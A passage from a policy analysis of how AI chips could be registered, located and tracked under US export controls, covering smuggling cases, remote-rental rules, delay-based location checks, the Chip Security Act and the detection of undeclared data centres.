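Once a distributor or reseller has resold the chips, Nvidia and the server builder are generally not liable for diversion unless they had "knowledge" that the buyer planned it. They must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them. Foreign resellers are also subject to US export law, but American officials may need another government's help to see their records or visit their premises. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that checks on export documents would work best for direct sales by American companies,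 which leaves out the resellers that pose much of the risk.

BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these record cumulative shipments, not what a data centre contains today. It required inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centres with a special authorisation called Data Center Validated End User. Avellar and Grunewald proposed these requirements as a model for other owners. Two months after they proposed this, BIS abolished the authorisation in its November 2026 rule, according to National Law Review, although the general programme for trusted buyers remains.

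Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips usually take a shorter route, because the designer installs them in its own data centres and rents them out. An ownership register would need few updates for such chips, but it would list them under Google or Amazon, which would reveal little about who was using them. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it planned to use up to one million TPUs through Google's cloud. That month, Amazon said it had built a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic was using.

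A short supply route also leaves fewer records to compare. When a server builder sells GPUs to a cloud company, an auditor can check the seller's figures against the buyer's. If Google designs a TPU, takes delivery of it and keeps it, the main independent record is the foundry's. Foundries can leave Google's chips out of their quarterly reports to BIS, so a register would need its own access to the foundry's records.

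Other companies have also begun to buy TPUs. In December 2025 Broadcom, which helps Google design them, said Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of TPU racks from it. If such sales become common, a tracker will need the same records of buyers and resales for TPUs as for GPUs.

Start-ups have the fewest customers, so registering their early units would take little effort. Etched's first rack went to one of its investors, and outsiders could use the HC1 through Taalas's chatbot without owning a chip. Registration could become harder as production grows, especially since Nvidia and AMD can sell the LPU and the HC1 through their existing distributors.

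For some start-ups, the hardest transfer is now the first one, from the foundry to the designer. Under the November rule, a foundry needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The rule makes new designers more visible to BIS, but it doesn't create a record of the chips' later owners.

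### How GPUs go missing

Grunewald and Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is a good argument for a register. Analysts had to work from reported cases and market information because nobody could compare a list of exported chips with the chips still in place.

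In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the accused used non-working replica servers to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. They allegedly put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the local law firm during an inspection. If the charges are right, an inspector who only compared stickers with a list could have found that they all matched.

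In August 2026 Taiwan also indicted nine people for allegedly smuggling Supermicro servers to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. In July the authorities there had detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying documents. If a register accepted reports only from sellers, smugglers or a dishonest employee could falsify them, so the buyer, the carrier and the data centre should each confirm a transfer.

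The investigation of Megaspeed International shows that diversion can be hard to distinguish from lawful business. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that the Singapore-based company built data centres in South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold their computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. US authorities suspect that it also diverted chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether chips or servers that passed through Malaysia were sent on to undeclared destinations.

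Company names can also conceal the real owner. A front company may have a legitimate-looking address and no visible connection to China, while a Chinese firm controls it through several other companies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for such links before a sale. A register would need to record each owner's ultimate parent as well as the name on the invoice. Someone would also have to recheck the parent later, since a company can change owners without any of its chips moving.

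Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export and transit of powerful American AI chips, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*. In November 2026, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. If the final requirement mentions only GPUs, operators might not have to report TPUs or LPUs.

### The licensed chips

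China can also obtain American GPUs legally. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence data showing that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, released the figures under the Export Control Reform Act (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026).

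The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, both GPUs. Tencent received permission for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). All three are on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of supporting the Chinese military.

An approval is only permission to ship. In May, Reuters reported that no H200s had reached China under the new licences, and in July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. An estimate of China's computing power based on the licence count could therefore be wrong by hundreds of thousands of GPUs. A register would avoid this error by recording a transfer only when the buyer confirmed that the chips had arrived.

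### Whether specialised chips are worth smuggling

Specialised chips should attract fewer illegal buyers than GPUs, partly because a buyer needs more than the chip. To get good performance from a TPU, a buyer would need much of Google's racks, network connections and software. To run a large language model on LPUs, a buyer would need more than a hundred chips and a compiler that could plan the work across all of them.

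The manufacturer can also help enforce the rules by refusing updates, repairs and technical advice to customers who aren't on its list. An unlisted GPU owner can often get help elsewhere, but an unlisted owner of a start-up's chip may have nobody else to ask. This lack of support should lower the chip's resale price and make a theft easier to notice.

Hardwired chips are different because their buyers need so little from the maker. One person could use a single HC1 card. They would still need some basic software to pass text in and out, but not a compiler to adapt new models to the hardware.

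Smugglers would still have little reason to take the current HC1, because its model is small and free to download, and a newer model could make the chip almost worthless within months. A chip containing a powerful secret model would be much more attractive, since the smuggler would be selling the model along with the computer. Experts might also recover the weights by photographing the chip's wiring under a microscope, as people have done with older mask ROMs. This would be much harder on a 6-nanometre chip, especially if they didn't know how Taalas turns weights into wiring.

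A chip with few potential buyers may still be diverted if one of them is a government or a large company. In the Sophgo case, a documented diversion of a non-GPU AI chip, the dies ended up in Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei had no trouble finding software for them because they were made for its own product. The usual argument about resale value doesn't apply when the final user orders the design through someone else.

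The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases concern Nvidia hardware, but they are weak evidence that other finished chips are hard to smuggle, because Nvidia sells far more AI chips on the open market than the designers of specialised chips do, which gives smugglers more chances to obtain them. The reported orders for LPUs from China, which Nvidia denies, suggest that some buyers there may want a specialised inference chip if they can run it beside other processors.

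For now, TPUs and early start-up chips are probably less attractive to smugglers than GPUs. Low resale value is less likely to deter smuggling of hardwired chips if they contain models that many people want but cannot download.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. After the United States tightened its export rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese companies without sending any hardware to China.

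BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that largely reverses this position. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that exceeds the limit of 12 million TPP for customers from China and certain other countries combined. Sites that work as one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings.

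The restriction can also apply long after the first sale. A data centre that bought GPUs for local customers needs permission if it later rents enough of them to Chinese companies, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already providing this much access must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, when the rule took effect.

Besides checking the first buyer, exporters such as Nvidia must now get information about the data centre's customers, including who controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

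Sales to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other newly restricted countries don't need a licence if the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, other end users, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the number of chips and the transaction date. This is close to a register of first sales, but the required details don't include serial numbers. BIS could learn that a company had received 1,000 H200s but not whether the 1,000 chips an inspector later found were the same ones.

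The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale questions whether existing law supports everything in it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control rentals. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity.

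Specialised chips raise a further problem because customers often buy a model's output without controlling the hardware. A company that rents a GPU can load its own model, while someone who uses an HC1 over the internet only sends text and receives an answer. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "remote access", although the term usually means renting computing capacity. Holland & Knight reports that BIS also wants exporters to consider whether a data centre's customer is providing AI models to Chinese companies. BIS should state whether selling answers from a hardwired chip counts as providing access to that chip's TPP.

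Under one exemption, data centres may provide unlimited access for systems that only recommend products, services or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This might suit hardwired chips well, because a chip with a recommendation model built into it would remain within the exemption unless someone replaced the hardware. An operator could switch a GPU from running a recommendation system to generating text without changing the chip.

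### The same chip in different units

The rental limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H200s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right, because dividing 12 million TPP by 330 gives about 36,000 per chip, which matches Nvidia's newer B200.

The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, so either can serve as the standard unit for arithmetic. Google's published figures for Ironwood, the TPU it introduced in 2025, give a TPP of about 36,900, or 2.3 H200s. Ironwood has about 1.5 times the H200's memory bandwidth, and it can train models. The conversion rate differs only modestly depending on whether the tracker uses arithmetic or memory bandwidth.

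The HC1 has no such stable conversion rate. Its TPP of 2,176 is 0.14 of an H200's, and it is of no use for training. For a single user of Llama 3.1 8B, its claimed 17,000 tokens per second equals the output of about 74 H200s at the 230 tokens per second reported by Nvidia, or 57 at the theoretical limit of 300.

Comparing total output gives another result. Each token requires about 16 billion operations, so an H200's arithmetic circuits could produce at most about 124,000 tokens per second across all users. If the GPU keeps 30 per cent of its circuits busy, as Etched assumed, it produces about 37,000. One HC1 serving one user would then produce a little under half as many tokens as an H200.

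| Chip | H200s by TPP | H200s by speed for one user | Can it train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU (Ironwood) | 2.3 | About 1.5, judging by memory bandwidth | Yes |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.6 | Depends on the whole group of LPUs | Not designed for it |
| Taalas HC1 | 0.14 | About 57 to 74, on its one model | No |

These differences also affect the rental rule. A limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 5,500 HC1s or 758 H200s. At the speeds above, the HC1s would produce about 94 million tokens per second and the H200s about 28 million, so the limit would allow more than three times as much output from hardwired chips, if BIS classified them under 3A090 at all. However, the HC1s would run only a small model, while the H200s could run or train many others.

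### What each entry should contain

A register should store the facts used to calculate a chip's H100 equivalent. If a regulator recorded an HC1 only as "0.14 H100s", it could not work out later how many users the chip could serve. With the original facts, the regulator could also change the formula without asking every owner to register again.

| Information | Entry for an Nvidia H200 | Entry for a Taalas HC1 |
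|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second | To be declared by the designer, with the bit length and maximum number of simultaneous users |
| Where the weights are stored | HBM, which the owner can rewrite | Mask ROM, which nobody can rewrite |
| Speed of access to the weights | About 4.8 terabytes per second | Up to 17,000 uses of every weight per second, by Taalas's claim |
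| Ability to train | Yes | No |
| Built-in model | None | Llama 3.1 8B, with the version of the masks |
| Chips needed for a complete system | Depends on the model | One for this model; 84 for DeepSeek R1 at the same density |

Each entry would also need the chip's identifier, owner, ultimate parent company, operator, location and condition. For specialised chips, the register should link all the parts of a system. Otherwise an inspector might see 84 HC1-type chips as 84 small computers and miss the large model they run together. If a hardwired chip accepts adapters, the entry should mention this too.

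Large rentals belong in a separate record linked to the ownership record, because tenants may change every day while the owner stays the same. Cloud companies already keep billing records, so they could report customers who use more than a certain amount of computing. These reports would be especially useful for TPUs and Trainium chips, whose owners are easy to identify but whose users may be on the other side of the world.

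Such a database would be attractive to spies and competitors. Sastry and colleagues ask whether a register could cover only large operators, which would reduce the threat to privacy. A limit based on TPP might work for GPUs. But if the limit were 100 H100-equivalents, a company could own more than 720 HC1s without registering them. At the HC1's density, that many chips could hold eight complete copies of DeepSeek R1. A better exemption would have one limit for chips that can train models and another, based on output and model size, for chips that can only run them.

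## Checking that declared chips are where they should be

A register lists the location an owner has declared, which someone still has to check. Inspectors can visit, but in the Supermicro case the accused had allegedly prepared replica servers for them to find. A remote check can instead establish roughly where a chip is. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do this, because the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends timing the chip's reply to a message instead.

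### How a delay becomes a distance

The method needs trusted servers in known places, called landmarks. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and uses the chip's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine.
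4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Nobody can record a reply in advance, because the number is new each time. A computer near the landmark can't answer for a distant chip either, unless it has the chip's private key.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back,

maximum distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

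A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably closer, because indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign the number both lengthen the round trip.

IAPS tried the calculation on real network measurements, using a landmark in Osaka. A message from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the sender within 933 kilometres of Osaka and so outside China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the sender within 4,848 kilometres. A chip within that distance could be in China, but it could also be anywhere in Japan. The owner has therefore not shown that the chip is outside China, and a regulator would have a reason to investigate.

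A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A fast reply is much better evidence that a chip is nearby, because its owner can easily delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light.

However, light travels faster in air than in fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and a smuggler with a radio or laser link could in theory exploit the difference. If the regulator allowed for this, the Tokyo reply would give a maximum distance of 1,400 kilometres, just enough to include Shanghai. The stricter assumption would also make many correctly declared chips fail, perhaps more than half by Brass and Aarne's rough estimate. A landmark in Tokyo would be better, because a correctly declared chip could then reply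 much faster.

### What the method can and cannot establish

Delay checks work well for ruling out a distant country. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts their median accuracy at about 60 miles (97 kilometres). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeats a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best. Either accuracy would distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two data centres on opposite sides of the Singapore–Malaysia border.

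Finding a chip's exact position is also easier to sabotage. In one experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers selectively delayed their replies and moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved it by about 700 kilometres. Adding delay is much less useful to an attacker who has to show that a chip is near a particular landmark.

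The check can't show who is using a chip or what the chip is computing. It wouldn't reveal, for example, that a Malaysian data centre was renting GPUs to a Chinese company. A chip that never responds may be smuggled, broken, switched off or on a private network. A register makes a missing response more useful, because the regulator knows which chips should have responded.

The method also fails if someone extracts the private key, because a cheap computer in Tokyo could then sign challenges for a GPU in Shanghai. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the key as impossible to extract, but GeoComply sells location checks and so has a commercial interest in that claim. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract it. They propose recognising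 each GPU by its physical characteristics instead, and in small tests they re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Each specialised chip design would need its own tests.

### Which chips have the necessary features

A chip needs its own unique, protected key and a small processor or circuit to sign challenges. It should also have secure start-up, which stops the chip running altered firmware (its built-in control software) that might misuse the key. Updatable firmware lets the maker add the check after sale. The chip also needs a network path to the landmarks, usually through its server. It doesn't need an accurate clock if the landmark does the timing.

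Nvidia's GPUs already have most of this. Brass and Aarne point to security processors in Nvidia's chips and to the H100's protected area for sensitive computation. They think AMD's GPUs probably have something similar. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. Transformer also reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s.

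Google and Amazon have documented security chips for their servers. Google's Titan chip checks a server's firmware at startup and gives the server a cryptographic identity, and Amazon's Nitro chips do similar work. These chips could help to locate a server full of TPUs or Trainium chips, but their keys identify the server rather than the accelerators in it. If someone removed the accelerator boards and left the rest in place, the server could still pass an identity check. To detect this, each accelerator would need its own key, or the server would have to check regularly that the same boards were still attached.

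It is unconfirmed whether the Groq 3 LPU, Etched's system and Taalas's HC1 have keys that could support a location check. A regulator would have to ask their makers.

| Chip | Protected key | Support for location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Yes | Nvidia's software verifies the chip's identity |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | Yes | Demonstrated on the H100; Nvidia's software monitors both but does not verify their identity |
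| AMD GPUs | Probably | Might be possible through a firmware update |
| Google TPU and Amazon Trainium | In the server; unconfirmed for the chip itself | Could locate the server |
| Groq 3 LPU, Etched system, Taalas HC1 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

A hardwired chip could have a private key, but the designer couldn't store it with the weights, because the HC1's mask ROM is identical in every copy that contains the same model and each private key must be unique. Taalas could write a key into each chip after manufacture, or derive one from the start-up pattern of the chip's SRAM. The mask ROM would suit the public keys that chips use to recognise genuine landmarks, since these can be the same in every chip. Ansari describes a proposed security block for AI chips that stores public keys this way and needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. The HC1 has 53 billion, so space should not be an obstacle.

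If the HC1 has no suitable circuit, Taalas could not add one just by building in a new model, because only two wiring layers change between models. It would have to change the transistor layers underneath, but only once. Every later chip built on those layers would then have the circuit.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia presented a location-tracking service for its customers in December 2025 (Wccftech, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, 2025) and made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends Nvidia data about the GPUs' temperature, power use, faults and performance. The program can't change the server's settings, and anyone can inspect its source code.

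The software can also carry out attestation, in which a chip provides signed evidence of its identity and condition. According to Nvidia, the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. The check runs every day or whenever the customer asks.

Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but can't yet verify their identity. That includes the H200s that BIS has licensed for China. The H100 demonstration suggests that the limit is in Nvidia's software rather than the hardware.

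A genuine signature also doesn't show where a chip is. According to Nvidia's technical description from May, the system groups servers by the site under which the customer enrolled them. The description does not mention timing the servers' replies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system does use communication delays, but gives no technical details. Without a timing check, an owner could perhaps enrol a chip under a false site.

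On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software is meant to let customers prove the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits, and Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

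Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't say which GPUs the requirement covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. The announcement applies to neoclouds, so it may not cover a foreign company that buys GPUs for its own use.

In May, Fleet Intelligence's list of supported chips contained three generations of GPU and no LPU. If Nvidia sold LPUs to run beside another company's processors, as The Information reported Nvidia planned to do in China, the rack might have no Nvidia GPU to monitor either.

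### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making such checks compulsory. The version of the Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It did not specify the method, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

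The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that this version does not require companies to build in location tracking and accepts some of their existing security practices. Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor in the House, then offered a version as an amendment to the defence bill in June.

The June text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chips to China or another country of concern. It could be any of the following:

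- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a trusted operator, normally one with American headquarters, that it can account for every chip and has kept control of their operation, repair and disposal
- delay-based checks using a trusted landmark
- another method that the department finds convincing

The department could require different methods in different regions. It could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, in effect a chip register for exports. It could waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage to foreign competitors, subject to several conditions.

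The defence bill agreement that Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 includes both this Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. She described the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the June text's flexible approach, but Congress had not yet published the final wording.

The Act would cover chips classified under 3A090 and related entries, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It would exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Its effect on specialised chips would therefore depend on the same TPP estimates as the export rules do.

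| Chip | Covered by the June text? | Most practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU (Ironwood) | Yes, at a TPP of about 36,900 | Google's own statements for data centres it controls |
| Groq 3 LPU | Yes, at a TPP of about 9,600 | Audits, unless Nvidia can add a delay-based check |
| Etched system, 2026 | Depends on its TPP | Audits, unless Etched can add a delay-based check |
| Taalas HC1 | Probably not at a TPP of 2,176, unless BIS considers it equivalent | Audits, if covered |

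The Act excludes microprocessors that are not "graphics processing units or similar products", which could cause disputes. Congress evidently meant to exclude ordinary central processors, but the maker of a very specialised AI chip might argue that its product is also excluded because it isn't similar to a GPU. The final law could prevent this by naming AI accelerators directly.

The Act also does not direct the Commerce Department to require physical changes to chips. This matters little for most recent Nvidia GPUs, which already have the necessary hardware. But the maker of a specialised chip without a protected key could meet the requirement through audits indefinitely instead of adding one.

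### Updating old chips or designing new ones

Because Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, it could add location checks to a large share of the world's AI chips by sending its customers a single firmware update. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that this could take as little as six months, whereas a major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years. The update would not reach chips whose owners refuse to install it, and smugglers would have a strong reason to refuse.

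Each designer of specialised chips would have to write and test its own update, if its hardware allowed one. But designers could share landmarks, which only have to exchange messages and check signatures. A landmark could serve a TPU as easily as a GPU if their makers agreed on a common format. The government could publish one before many more designs reach the market.

New companies have an advantage because they have sold so few chips. If a company's total output to date doubles every year and it adds a key to every new chip, three-quarters of all the chips it has made will have one in two years. If the redesign takes two years, none will by then. Etched and Taalas would therefore do best to add the feature before large-scale production, while Nvidia can rely on hardware it has already sold. More ambitious security features would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls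 would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Neither approach is urgent for TPUs in Google's own data centres. Google controls the buildings, the servers and the chips, and an auditor could compare its records with the foundry's. Delay checks would become more useful if Google sold many TPUs to customers abroad.

### Objections to location checks

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the proposed tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of their technical feasibility first. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence each answer part of this objection, but neither shows that delay checks would work reliably on millions of chips whose owners are trying to cheat. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time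 tracking isn't feasible at scale, partly because chips sit inside complicated systems that outsiders can't easily inspect. The June text avoids some of this difficulty because it calls only for reliable checks on diversion and allows audits. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* similarly replies that companies could choose the method that suits them.

Cost seems a weaker objection. Brass and Aarne thought that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or the price of roughly 80 to 420 H100s. Audits would cost more per site, and companies would also face paperwork. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with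 a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules added another time-consuming layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening. He could not yet say whether business would slow. He would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

The security objections are more serious. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reports concerns that tracking functions could give hackers new ways to attack a chip and lead other countries to impose similar requirements. Chinese officials have already summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking functions in its H20, though Nvidia denies that the chip has any. Foreign customers might buy from Huawei instead if they believed Washington could monitor or disable their hardware.

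Supporters reply that a delay check needs no backdoor or kill switch (a function for disabling the chip remotely). The chip only has to sign a random number, and the check reveals nothing about the customer's data to the landmark. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and claims that the Act forbids kill switches. But the June wording provides only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require one. An explicit ban would address foreign customers' concerns better.

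Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than a location check needs, including how heavily customers use their GPUs. Nvidia offers this service to help customers run their data centres, but a foreign company might not want Nvidia to have the information, especially if BIS could ask for it. A separate program that only answered challenges would be easier to justify, and easier for designers of specialised chips to copy because they would not need to build a monitoring service like Nvidia's.

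## Finding chips that nobody has declared

A location check works only if the regulator knows that a chip exists and the owner lets it reply. Smuggled chips, or chips that a government has kept off a register, have to be found from outside, by looking for signs of the buildings, electricity, equipment and people they need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use such signs to choose sites for inspection, where inspectors must then go inside to check for AI chips.

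### What gives a data centre away

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans around the building or on its roof, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Satellite images also show construction, from land clearing to finished roofs. In the United States, operators normally need an air-quality permit for the generators, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the planned number of buildings.

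The cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site uses, because almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. On one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit document implied almost the same figure. But when Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

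Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the companies operating data centres were not trying to hide them. The database concentrates on the largest sites, and Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

Specialised chips make estimates of a site's computing capacity less reliable. A tracker can estimate the site's power use from its cooling equipment, but must also know which chips it contains to work out its computing capacity. Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from the site's owner, for example by assuming that a new Google site uses recent TPUs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly proposes calculating a site's computing speed from its energy use. Either calculation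 could be badly wrong if an unknown owner had filled the building with hardwired chips.

Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. This is due to the building's design rather than the chips, which produce heat like any others. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators fit more power into each rack.

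Purchases can reveal a site that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart expect a secret AI project to leave a trail of payments for chips and other data-centre equipment. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. A buyer of HC1s would leave a shorter trail, because the cards fit into ordinary servers and need no special cooling, so the most distinctive purchase would be the cards themselves.

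Tracking researchers is a good way to detect secret training but a poor way to detect secret inference. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, few enough for a government to notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. Running a finished model takes much less expertise, and a hardwired chip needs almost no software work. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that Taalas itself had only one engineer working on software, part-time.

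Insiders may also report a hidden site. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a small site has few insiders. Acting on a tip could also be difficult. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.

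### How small a site can become before the signs disappear

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how the physical signs of a GPU data centre change with its size.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Other customers with a similar, constant demand for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals, cryptocurrency mines |
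| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hotels and hospitals | Supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

A 10-megawatt site can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small is unusual. At 1 megawatt a site no longer needs the towers, and at 100 kilowatts it fits in a 12-metre container.

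Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite searches reliable down to about 10 megawatts. They rely mainly on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres.

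Investigators can also use electricity records to look for undeclared chips. Most businesses use much less power at night, whereas a busy data centre's demand hardly changes. But there may be between 10,000 and 30,000 ordinary data centres above 100 kilowatts worldwide, so investigators would still have to rule out many innocent sites. The utility also has to cooperate, and its records may not include a site that generates its own electricity.

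All these limits apply only if nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide.

Scher calls a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable". According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 100 high-end gaming GPUs have as much computing power as 33 H100s. A government that wanted to account for every group of a few dozen AI chips would therefore also have to track gaming computers.

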